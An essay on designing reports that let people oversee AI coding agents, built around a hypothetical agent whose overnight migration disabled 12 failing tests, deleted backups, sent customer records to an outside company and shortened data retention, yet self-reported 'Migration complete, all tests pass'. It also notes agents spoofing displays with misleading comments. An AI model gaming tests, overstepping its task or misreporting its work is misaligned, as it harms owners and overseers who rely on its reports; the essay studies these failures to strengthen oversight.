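There are good reasons to show the self-report first. It takes seconds to read, and it can explain why the agent did something, which a list of commands often can't. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 63% of their sample, and the robot tests suggest that people should take an agent's admission of failure seriously. The owner can also ask the agent questions, which agents answered well in Xu and colleagues' tests.

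The argument against reading the agent's self-report first is that the owner would be relying on the agent's judgement of its own work when that judgement most needs checking. Claims of success are weak evidence, and reports on bad runs are about as detailed as reports on good ones. Reading the self-report first also makes the owner more likely to read nothing else.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend displaying the self-report alongside the plan and the log, and marking any outcome claim that has no verifying action in the log. Suppose the last test run in the migration was action 520, and the agent never compared the number of records in the old and new databases. The owner would see this:

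- "All tests pass": 1,188 of 1,200 passed at action 520. The agent disabled the other 12 at action 212, and the run does not cover changes after action 520.
- "Migration complete": no verifying action found.

These marks reveal action 212 and show the owner that the later changes are untested. They don't reveal the deleted backups, the customer records or the new retention setting, because the self-report contains no claims about them.

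One way to catch those actions is to require the agent to answer fixed questions in its report, such as "Did you delete anything?", "Did you send data outside the shop's systems?" and "Did you change any settings?" An agent that did one of these things would then have to either report it or answer falsely. Software can check a "no" against the log, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's matching rules already treat such a claim as supported only if no log entry touches the thing it names. If the agent answered "no" to the second question, the software would find action 431 and flag the answer as false.

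Requiring reports to answer fixed questions also guards against agents leaving things out to pass checks on their claims. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to claim less. Without the required questions, an agent could pass every check by writing only "Finished".

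## Briefing rules from the military and the intelligence services

Asking an agent fixed questions resembles how military commanders tell their staffs in advance what to report. Officers and intelligence analysts also write for busy readers who can't check most of what they read, and their organisations have written rules based on long experience. The main US documents are public, as are investigations into briefings about Iraq that misled their readers.

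### The main point first

Army Regulation 25-50, which governs the US Army's letters and memos, includes the rule "bottom line up front." Writers are to put the recommendation, conclusion or reason for writing near the beginning, so a commander who stops reading after a few lines has already seen the most important points.

The shop's agent already follows this rule, since its self-report, "Migration complete, all tests pass", is short and opens with its conclusion. The rule determines where the main point goes, but the writer still decides which fact is the main point.

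### What the commander needs to know

A situation report, or sitrep, is a routine account that a unit sends at set times under fixed headings. These typically cover what has happened since the last report, the current situation, what comes next and what the unit needs. Fixed headings make facts easier to find, and a fixed schedule makes a missing report noticeable. The format suits the shop's nightly maintenance because the owner can compare one morning's report with another's. It suits a one-off migration less well, because the usual headings may have no place for the unusual part of the job.

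The commander's critical information requirements, or CCIRs, are a list of the facts a commander needs to make decisions in time. They let the reader choose the topics. A headquarters receives so much information that it can hide the few items that matter, and CCIRs are meant to address this. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide by trainers who observe US joint headquarters, divides the list into questions about the enemy and the surroundings and questions about the commander's own forces. Staff officers propose the questions while they plan an operation. According to Marine Corps University's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)*, only the commander can approve them.

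The J7 guide links each requirement to a decision, in the form "if this happens, consider that action". It also recommends that headquarters specify who should be told, how soon, and whether an email is enough or a phone call is needed. It separates these requirements from "wake-up criteria", the events a commander should hear about immediately even if there is nothing to decide. According to the guide, mixing the two draws senior commanders into small matters.

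The shop's owner could write a similar list before the migration.

| What the owner needs to know | Decision it supports | When to tell the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data has left the shop's systems | Whether to ask the recipient to delete it | At once, by phone |
| The agent has deleted something with no known copy | Whether to stop the run | At once, by phone |
| A setting that controls how long the shop keeps data has changed | Whether to change it back | Before the system next erases data |
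| The agent has changed the tests of its own work | Whether to accept the work | In the morning report |

A list is easy to write once the four actions are known, but an owner writing one beforehand might not think of the tests at all. The J7 guide says that senior commanders can't predict every decision they will face, and that much of the information behind their major decisions comes from conversations and broad assessments, not from the operations room. It advises them to revise the list as conditions change. It also describes operations centres that stopped tracking a significant event before they had finished dealing with it. The shop's report should therefore keep action 431 open until the outside company confirms that it has deleted the customer records.

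### How sure the writer is, and why

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive calls for reports to put the main message first and, when a report has several judgements, for that message to reflect all of them. An agent's report with several judgements would not meet this standard if its main message were "Migration complete".

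Other rules in the directive help readers judge how well each confident statement is supported. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what would change if it were wrong. Words for probability have fixed ranges, so "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%.

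Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a likelihood describes an event and a confidence level describes the basis for the estimate. For example, a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads, and someone who has tested the coin can have high confidence in that estimate. But the directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies use them inconsistently, according to research from the National Intelligence University.

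The directive also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. For recurring reports, it asks them to note any change in a judgement but lets them say nothing if there is none. The shop should not copy that exemption, since silence can also mean that a check has crashed.

Neither the directive nor the J7 guide includes a test of whether its rules improve decisions. The evidence for the rules comes mostly from briefings that went wrong. The National Intelligence University traces the directive's rules on uncertainty to a 2004 law, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

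### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

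The estimate had three versions: the full classified text, the Key Judgments that summarised it, and a public CIA paper. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, examined the classified versions in its 2005 *Case Study*. In the full text, the agencies acknowledged that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. They did so on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

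The full text was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The WMD Commission thought this length encouraged policymakers to rely on the Key Judgments, which had fewer caveats, and made it seem that there was plenty of evidence behind them. The Key Judgments did include a warning that the agencies lacked specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programmes, and a reference to a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau, which came at the end.

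The public paper, which the CIA released a week before lawmakers were to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004), went further. It changed "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons) to "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents." It also did not mention the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's bureau. A Senate committee concluded that cutting the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

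Careless shortening may not be the whole explanation. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the public paper dates from July 2002, before the estimate it supposedly summarised. He treats the paper as part of an effort to build public support for the invasion. An agent's self-report can be similarly flawed when it follows the agent's plan more closely than the log. Rules about caveats do little good if the writer isn't working from the evidence.

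*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the full estimate, despite its many qualifiers, also did not adequately explain the uncertainties to policymakers. The WMD Commission attributed this partly to "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The figure of up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, for example, rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its capacity to produce them. The claim that Iraq had added much of that stockpile in the past year depended on satellite images of trucks and depots, which analysts had misread. One senior analyst told the commission that confidence about chemical weapons came partly from confidence about biological ones. The evidence for biological weapons came almost entirely from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

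Better wording could have shown readers how little the agencies knew, but the estimate would still have been wrong, because most of the agencies held the same false belief.

### The President's daily briefs

Each morning the President also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles on current intelligence. The commission saw only a limited selection of these articles, but found that they had the estimate's faults in a "magnified" form. Titles were sometimes more alarming than the articles. Some articles credited several sources for information that came mainly from one, and some used a source's claims months after an official notice had identified him as a fabricator.

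A White House (2005) release quotes the commission's view that the intelligence in the briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress received in the estimate. But the briefs' headlines and repetition gave the impression of many confirming reports where there were few. Readers' questions also added to the repetition. When one policymaker asked for more on a subject, the answer often went out in the same format, and the number of articles could make the subject look more important to the other readers.

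The shop's owner could be misled in the same way if the agent's self-report, its running commentary and a model's summary of that commentary all describe the migration as a success. All three rest on the agent's own account, so a report should count them as one source.

The WMD Commission recommended replacing "snappy" headlines with labels of two or three words, such as "North Korea-Nuclear". This seems to conflict with putting the bottom line first, and with Tufte's advice to state the problem in the title of the Columbia slide. A report on an agent can avoid most of the conflict by putting logged facts in headlines and leaving judgements to the text. For example, the headline could be "Agent sent customer records to an outside company" rather than "Agent leaked customer data", which would be wrong if the shop had agreed to the transfer.

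### One page on the overnight run

The report below applies these rules to the migration. Its error estimates come from the earlier table of expected losses, and details such as the retention periods are invented. In a working version, each action number would link to its entry in the log.

> Overnight migration: report to the owner
>
> I recommend not switching to the new database yet, because the agent copied the customer records but never checked that all of them arrived. It also sent customer records to an outside company and took three other actions that need your decision. The most urgent decision is listed first.
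>
> 1. The agent cut the time that the system keeps records from 24 months to six (action 588). I suggest changing it back before tonight's clean-up, unless you wanted this. A mistake is unlikely (20–45%). Confidence is low, because the log does not contain your retention policy.
> 2. The agent sent names, addresses and phone numbers to an address-checking company (action 431). I suggest asking the company to delete them unless your contract covers this. A mistake is unlikely (20–45%). Confidence is moderate, because the company is on your approved list but your instruction did not mention sending it data.
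> 3. The agent disabled 12 of 1,200 tests (action 212), and the other 1,188 passed (action 520). I suggest asking a programmer to look at the 12. There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) of a mistake. Confidence is low, because the log does not show why they failed.
> 4. The agent deleted the old backups (action 305) before it had finished copying the records (action 420). I suggest finding out whether another copy exists. A mistake is very unlikely (5–20%). Confidence is low, because the log covers only this run.
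>
> A second agent, which read the log but not the first agent's report, thinks a mistake at action 431 is likely (55–80%), because an address check does not need phone numbers.
>
> Nobody has checked whether the old and new databases hold the same number of records, or whether anything broke after the last test run (actions 521 to 600). Software compared the other 596 actions with your limits and found nothing, but no person has read them.
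>
> The account of what the agent did comes from the log. The chances of error are a language model's judgement.

The page takes under two minutes to read, which leaves most of the half hour for the four log entries. Borrowing the directive's vocabulary has a weakness, though. The word "unlikely" appears beside the action with the largest expected loss, $15,000, while the action with a "roughly even chance" of being wrong has an expected loss of only $1,000. An owner who skims for the most probable mistakes would start with the tests. The page therefore puts the most urgent decisions first, and a real page should probably print the possible loss beside each chance.

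The confidence levels are also less reliable than they look, because a language model can write "confidence is moderate" as easily as "confidence is low". The reason given after each level is more useful, since the owner can check it, for instance by looking up the contract with the address-checking company.

### Questions, rivals and responsibility

The rules about order, sources and gaps apply easily to an agent's report, which can follow some of them better than an intelligence brief can. The analysts working on Iraq had thin evidence about a government that was hiding things. The owner has a log of the agent's run, so a link to it can often settle the kind of question that the analysts could only answer with an estimate.

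The practices around a brief are harder to copy. A policymaker can question its writer, and the owner can question the agent. The agent may answer factual questions about its run well, as agents did in Xu and colleagues' tests, but its explanation of why it sent the phone numbers is less dependable. The owner should treat that explanation as another self-report and ask for the log entry that supports it.

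The commission judged the dissents in the Iraq estimate at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view, and concluded that the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing." It wanted groups that would argue against the accepted view and be "licensed to be troublesome", though it called them at best an incomplete solution. It said analysts also had to test other explanations before they formed a judgement.

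A second agent can play the rival's role only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each agent misses half of the consequential errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a quarter of the errors, so the second agent catches an extra 25%. If the second agent misses 80% of the errors that the first misses, both will miss 40%, so the second agent catches only an extra 10%. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to be close to the second case, because they would tend to find the same actions reasonable.

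Giving the second agent different information should help, as when a fresh model caught most of the false claims in the robot tests. It seems sensible to give it the owner's instruction and the log, and perhaps to use a model from another company. Removing the first agent's commentary should make the second less likely to adopt the first's view, which METR's analysis agents sometimes did. The shop could then plant known errors in old logs and count how many both agents miss.

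The second agent should have to cite an action and give a reason that the owner can check, as with the phone numbers. Simply ordering it to disagree would achieve little, because if it objects to every run, the owner learns nothing just from seeing an objection.

The page also should not reduce the disagreement to a vote. The commission criticised the phrase "most agencies believe" because the dissenting agency may know more than the majority, and one official complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, whatever the subject. Writing "two of three agents found no problem" would likewise leave out the phone numbers.

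An agent can't be held responsible for its report the way an analyst can. Directive 203 requires agencies to review their reports against its standards and train their analysts every year, and it provides an independent official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. An analyst who writes a misleading brief may have to defend it to colleagues and superiors. An agent has no reputation or job to lose, so a person has to answer for its report, such as the employee who set the agent up and decides when its reports are good enough to rely on.

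Fear of blame can also spoil reports. The commission found that officials were passing trivial terrorism reports to their superiors so that no one could later accuse them of ignoring the reports. An employee held responsible only for omissions has the same incentive, so the shop should also hold the employee responsible for the report's length.

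## Who decides what a report puts first

The employee who sets up the shop's agent may never have chosen what its report puts first, because the software came with a default order. The user can write a policy before the run, the developer can set a default, and the agent can decide as it works. Most products combine all three, and the user, developer and agent each have information the others lack.

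| Decider | Knows best | Can't be sure of | Whose interest it serves | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's policy | What the shop can't afford to lose | What will happen in the run | The user's, but not always that of staff or customers | Leaves out whatever nobody foresaw |
| Developer's default | Which faults recur across many customers | This shop's contracts, backups and rules | The average user's, and the developer's own | Suits most users and fails the unusual one |
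| Agent's judgment | What happened in this run | Whether it understood the task | Whatever its training rewarded | Repeats in the report the mistake it made in the work |

### What each decider has to go on

Leaving the choice to users makes sense if they bear the consequences and can say in advance which facts matter. The shop's owner bears most of the consequences, but the customers whose records went to an outside company also have an interest and aren't consulted. The second condition is harder to meet. The owner knows what the contract with the address-checking company allows but can't list an event they haven't imagined. A commander's list of information requirements has the same limit.

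Many users never choose their settings, so the fact that most keep a default is weak evidence that they want it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, high effort sometimes took so long that the interface seemed frozen. When users complained that the agent had become less intelligent, the company added notices and a selector to show that they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after more complaints.

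A developer sees the problems of many customers and can test a display before releasing it. But it has to choose one starting view for beginners and specialists alike, and its interests only partly overlap with its customers'. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would silently interfere with some of Claude's answers, about 0.03% of traffic by its estimate. Willison (2026) objected to a model that would secretly give worse answers about AI hardware to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company soon withdrew the policy. A developer could also secretly influence what a report leaves out.

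The agent has the most detailed information about the run, and it can react to something nobody foresaw while there is still time to act. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an option, added to Claude Code in April, that lets Claude decide when to send a notification to the user's phone. However, the agent's ranking of what to report relies on the same understanding that led it to take the actions, so it has the same weakness as the agent's self-reports.

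An agent also writes some of the labels that people read. Before version 2.1.113, if the first line of an agent's command was a comment, Claude Code could display only that comment. An agent could have written "tidy up temporary files" above a command that deleted the backups, and the owner would have seen only the comment. Anthropic called this a way to spoof the interface, and Claude Code now displays the full command.

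A separate model can choose the headline instead of the agent. According to Anthropic, in a Claude Code view that lists several agents at once, a classifier now writes a headline for each agent, which replaces the raw text of its tool calls. The reader still depends on a model's opinion of what matters.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code, an agent that runs in a terminal, used to list the files it read and the patterns it searched for. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, replaced these lists with summary lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". The release notes didn't mention this change. Their only entry about these lines was that "Reading" would change to "Read" when a step finished.

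By mid-February the change had become a public dispute. Sawers (2026) described it in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, a post on a software company's blog that also covered a new open-source tool for seeing what the agent was doing. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the decision on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that when the product launched, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users had told the team that the output was overwhelming. The new display was meant to show the most relevant information and keep the rest within reach. Anthropic's staff had used it for over a month. Cherny said that most users preferred it, but that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users."

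Part of his argument was that a better model makes fewer mistakes, so people need to see less. This holds only if runs don't get longer faster than the error rate falls. An agent that gets 1% of 60 actions wrong makes 0.6 errors per run on average, while one that gets 0.5% of 600 wrong makes three.

Most of the developers who objected wanted only the file names back. One had used them to interrupt Claude and supply missing context before it wasted effort. A chief technology officer pointed out that files with "payment" in their names can belong to unrelated parts of a business, and wanted to see within the first three seconds that Claude was looking in the right place before moving on to another task. Others asked what anyone could do with just the number of files. Cherny replied that the display had to strike a balance and that the team might hide more as models improved. He never said how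 the count would help someone correct the agent, and "Made 10 network requests" would be just as unhelpful to the shop's owner.

The most serious objection came from a developer who uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. This person told Cherny that sighted users had lost some convenience, but "I lost the ability to trust the tool." The short display no longer showed which files Claude was reading. Verbose mode, the alternative, also included the model's reasoning, the transcripts of helper agents and the full contents of files. A screen reader speaks every line in order, so its user can't glance past text that doesn't matter. The developer had to choose between "no information" and "all information", where the old display had offered something in between. The developer asked for a single on-off setting for file names.

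Anthropic instead changed verbose mode to show the file names, with a keyboard shortcut to open the reasoning and other output. This met much of the demand, but some users didn't realise that a mode called "verbose" had become fairly brief. Cherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed it.

The argument doesn't show which display helps people catch more errors. The critics were the people annoyed enough to write, and Cherny gave no figures for the majority who preferred the new design. Some people do like less detail. In *Love the new finding information in codebase UI!*, a user of Cursor, a rival coding tool, praised its collapsed search results for taking up little space.

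Even a reliable majority wouldn't settle which display to use, because the minority may lose more than the majority gains. Suppose 90 of 100 users each save five minutes a week with the short display, while the other ten each lose an hour because they notice too late that the agent is reading the wrong files. Nine in ten prefer the short display, yet the group loses 150 minutes a week overall. An easy-to-find setting for switching displays would avoid most of that loss.

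Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares Claude Code with Qwen Code, a similar agent that, unlike Claude Code, showed the detailed view by default. At the time of the comparison, Qwen Code also kept a user's choice of view between sessions, while Claude Code reset it when the session ended.

On 17 February, version 2.1.45 of Claude Code began to show the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent worked. The name disappears when the step finishes, so it helps someone who watches the first few seconds but not someone who returns in the morning. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a patch written by a user, puts the names back into the finished lines. According to its description, the software already had the names and discarded them. In more recent versions, according to Anthropic, tool results stay collapsed until the user clicks on them.

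Accessibility problems can wait a long time because few people report them. Hinderer (2026), in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, asked other blind users to comment on an issue about a cursor that screen readers couldn't follow, after Anthropic's project had closed and locked three earlier reports. In July, about five months after the complaint, Anthropic added a screen reader mode, which Anthropic (2026) describes as plain, labelled lines in reading order, without boxes or redrawn text. Users have to turn it on.

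Anthropic made a similar choice about Claude's reasoning. Cherny said the interface hides it "since most people don't look at it", and leaving out the summaries also makes responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on, but Futurism reports that developers at workshops in London still complained about losing the text.

How often people read part of a report is a poor guide to its importance. The shop's owner might open a list of deleted files only one night in a hundred, but on that night it might be the most important part.

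### A word limit that made the work worse

Telling an agent to write less can change its work, while hiding its output does not. Anthropic found that its Opus 4.7 model was wordier than earlier ones, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

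Anthropic's internal testing over several weeks had found no loss of quality from the word limits in Claude Code's prompt. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, the company then ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect. In one of these tests, the word limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April and concluded that the limits, together with other prompt changes, had hurt code quality.

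The drop was small and appeared in only one evaluation. Two other faults had also affected Claude Code that spring, so it is unclear from users' complaints how much harm the word limits did. Anthropic measured the quality of the work, so it is also unclear whether the shorter reports left out more. Anthropic doesn't explain the effect, but a plausible reason is that an agent rereads its own messages as it works, so a limit on what it writes for the user also limits its notes to itself.

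It is therefore safer to let the agent write as much as it needs and shorten the report in a separate step. The limit on final responses also had a weakness as a rule for reports. The one-page report on the overnight run is more than 300 words long, so under the developer's default the agent itself would have had to decide whether the migration "requires more detail".

Brevity can instead be the user's choice. In *Focus is the Main Feature*, Kras mentions that Anthropic later released an output style called Concise, and suspects it did so to rein in a newer, very verbose model.

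### When the deciders want different things

If the owner tells the agent to report in one sentence, the agent could follow the instruction by writing "Migration complete" and never mention that it deleted the backups. The owner has some right to a report this short, since it is their shop and their time. But they asked for brevity before the run, without knowing that there would be a deletion to leave out. The request is better read as a limit on the words spent on each fact than as permission to drop facts. The agent could include the deletion and still use one sentence: "Migration finished, but the agent deleted the old backups before copying ended."

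Overriding the owner here would take little of their time. At the rate found in real coding sessions, a run of 600 actions would include about two irreversible commands. At five seconds per line, reading about them would take around ten seconds a night, or roughly an hour a year.

Anthropic has overridden users in a related case. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission requests, but since July 2026 it asks before some destructive deletions even in that mode, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.208 Major Updates* (2026). The rule covers commands in which the computer fills in part of the text only when it runs them, so a reader may not be able to tell beforehand what they will delete. Someone who turns off permission requests wants fewer interruptions and probably hasn't considered this danger.

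An employer and an employee may both read reports on the same run. When a shop's programmer delegates a migration to an agent, the owner wants to know first whether customer data left the shop, while the programmer wants to know which tests are failing and what is left to do. The programmer might also prefer that the owner not see a list of clumsy instructions and abandoned attempts. A single ranking would serve one of them badly, but software can produce two reports from one log that put different facts first and include the same serious events.

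Employers already have some of this power. Claude Code lets an organisation install hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session, and Anthropic changed the software in February so that employees' settings can't disable them. What an employer receives can also change without anyone deciding that it should. When Anthropic added a log event containing the text of the model's responses, organisations already logging their employees' prompts would start receiving the responses too once they upgraded, unless they opted out. Each party should therefore be able to see what the other's report contains. Employees who suspect that a report is secretly about them have a reason to do risky work outside the system.

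People's criteria can also change while they review, as when two people in the aquarium task realised that the family's home state mattered. The shop's owner might open action 431, see phone numbers among the customer records, and realise that they matter more than addresses. A report with a fixed order would then no longer match the owner's priorities.

The software should let the owner add the new criterion and then search the whole log again, including the actions the owner has already read. It might find that action 250, a harmless-looking edit, copied phone numbers into a test file. The software should mark the report entries that have moved up, so the owner doesn't have to start the review again, and ask whether to keep the new criterion for future runs.

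Dropping a criterion needs more caution. An owner who hides all settings changes after a long morning may only be tired, so the change should last only for that review. The software also shouldn't move an item down just because the owner rarely opens it, since that would repeat the reasoning that led Anthropic to hide Claude's thinking.

### A minimum that nobody can switch off

A combined rule can let each party decide the part of the report it knows most about. Software checks the log for a short list of serious events, which the user, the employer and the agent can't remove from the report. The developer's defaults come next, and users can change them or add their own requirements. The agent may add facts but can't remove anything.

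| Part of the report | Who sets it | Who can remove it | Entries for the overnight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Developer, plus anything the law requires | No reader or agent | 305 (deleted backups), 431 (records sent out), 212 (disabled tests) |
| Defaults | Developer | User | "Migration complete" has no check behind it |
| User's additions | Owner or employer | Whoever added them | 588 (shorter data retention) |
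| Agent's additions | Agent | User | The address check did not need phone numbers |

The minimum here covers three kinds of event: deletions with no known copy, data sent outside the shop's systems, and changes to the tests, permissions or logging that help people check the agent. It should also include a line whenever the software couldn't check for one of these. If the owner had expected the deletion, they could have approved it in advance, and the report would have shortened it to "1 expected deletion" with a link.

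Action 588 isn't in the minimum, so an owner who forgot to ask about data retention would depend on the defaults or the agent to report the action. Adding every settings change to the minimum would fix this one case but fill future reports with harmless entries, so the minimum needs a length limit, as highlighted actions do.

An agent that can only add to a report may still be able to hide things. Twenty remarks that each took 90 seconds to check would use up the owner's whole half hour. A reassuring explanation beside a serious event, such as "Deleted old backups, no longer needed", might also keep the owner from looking further. The agent's additions should therefore go in their own section below the minimum, with a fixed number of lines and a clear label showing that the agent wrote them.

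Software also has to recognise the events. It can easily match a plain deletion command, but the agent might run a script that deletes the files, or copy customer records into an error report that goes to an outside service. Comparing the shop's files and settings before and after the run would reveal the deletion. The software would find the customer records only if it checked the contents of everything the agent sent out.

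Parts of the rule already exist in products. Since late October 2026, Claude Code has not let users approve an action from its list of recently blocked actions unless they can read it in full, even when the only obstacle is a short terminal window (Anthropic, 2026). In early November, Anthropic added a notice that appears when the automatic safety check returns no result for a helper agent's action. Before that, the main view showed nothing in these cases. These measures cover approvals and failed checks during a run, but not the report that someone reads afterward.

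Nobody seems to have tested the full combination. The hardest part may be agreeing on who writes the minimum list. If the developer writes it alone, the user is only trusting a different default. A developer that sells agents also has a reason to keep the list short, because a report that opens with a deletion makes the product look dangerous. If every employer writes its own, some will leave out events that embarrass them. Publishing the list and the date of every change would at least let users notice when an item disappeared. Claude Code's release notes didn't make this clear when the file names disappeared.

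## Legal duties to keep the full record

Laws rarely specify what a report must put first, but many require companies to keep the record behind it. Drug makers and securities firms have worked under such rules for decades, and the European Union now has some for AI. The rules differ in how much of the record someone has to read.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or uses it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Four articles deal with records and oversight.

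- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same with the logs it controls. It must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
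- Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it.

The words "under its control" matter for agents because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, several companies hold the records of a bank's agents and don't share them. A cloud company that holds only the network traffic may be neither provider nor deployer, in which case these articles don't require it to keep anything.

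These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start with most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

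Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Article 12 doesn't define an event or specify how much detail a log needs. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to fill these gaps, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. The drafts on logging were still unfinished at the end of 2025. The European Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the standards' availability, but the final law has fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Meanwhile, engineers have unofficial guides such as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, which suggests logging each use of the model and giving every run a unique number.

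Whether the Act covers an agent depends on the agent's purpose, not on how long it runs or how much damage it could do. According to the National Law Review's summary, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if each run took ten seconds. The shop's migration agent would not be high-risk, although it sent customer records to an outside company. The Act doesn't cover most coding agents either.

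It isn't always clear whom the duties cover. A system in an Annex III field can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. A shop that used a general-purpose agent to rank applicants could become the provider. The Commission has consulted on draft guidelines for such cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### Drug makers read the trail before release

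Drug factories keep audit trails, which the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines as secure, computer-generated, time-stamped records for reconstructing how data were created, changed or deleted. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets binding regulations that require a factory's quality unit to review production records before releasing a batch. The FDA counts the audit trail as part of those records, so a factory that stored its trail but never reviewed it would be in breach.

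The MHRA, the British regulator, doesn't require reviewers to read the whole audit trail. Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) lets them work from a list of relevant entries or from an exception report, which it calls "a validated search tool" for abnormal data or actions that the company has defined in advance. The review can leave out routine events such as log-ons and keystrokes. The reviewer still needs access to the raw data and must sign and date a statement of whether the review found any problems.

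EU rules are moving the same way. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computer systems in drug manufacturing, asks companies to use a risk assessment when considering whether to keep an audit trail, and to review the trail regularly. A 2025 draft of its replacement, published by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, would go further by barring anyone from editing the trail. The draft also states that "Reviewing all entries in an audit trail record may not be effective", so reviews should target the greatest risks. People who did not do the work would review the trail, normally before the batch is released. The drafting group had about 2,900 comments to work through, according to GMP Publishing, and the official timetable aimed to complete the rules in the last quarter of 2026.

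So regulators that require complete logs no longer expect reviewers to read them in full. This is reasonable support for highlighting, but none of the four documents gives data on how many faults a targeted review misses. The MHRA also sets the condition that filters be "validated", which most filters for agents are not. The shop's filter has an assumed recall of 0.5, and a drug maker would have to test that figure before relying on it.

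The FDA's approach to failed tests would also work well for AI agents. A factory may exclude a bad result if it has a sound scientific reason, but it must keep both the result and the reason in the record. It may not repeat a test until it passes, or save only the last version of a reprocessed analysis. Under this rule, the record of the overnight run would have to include the 12 failures and the reason for disabling the tests, as well as the 1,188 passes.

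The requirement to review before release transfers less well. A factory can hold a batch in its warehouse until someone has checked the trail, and the shop can wait before switching to the new database. But the customer records left the shop during the run, so a review afterwards could not have stopped them. The drug rules were also written for human operators. The PIC/S draft requires systems to log "all manual user interactions", which might not include an agent's actions, and a companion draft on AI would keep language models out of critical manufacturing steps.

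### Securities firms and their messages

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American securities firms to keep business communications for at least three years and some other records, such as ledgers, for at least six. Firms must store electronic records in a system that either prevents changes or keeps enough history to recreate the original. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, also requires supervision. Under its Rule 3110, firms must review correspondence according to risk and record who reviewed what and when. Just opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

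FINRA applies the same rules to AI. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, names summarizing and extracting information as member firms' most common use of generative AI. FINRA suggests that firms might store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check the results. Its advice on agents is more tentative. It warns that complicated, many-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and lists "how to track agent actions and decisions" among the things firms may want to consider.

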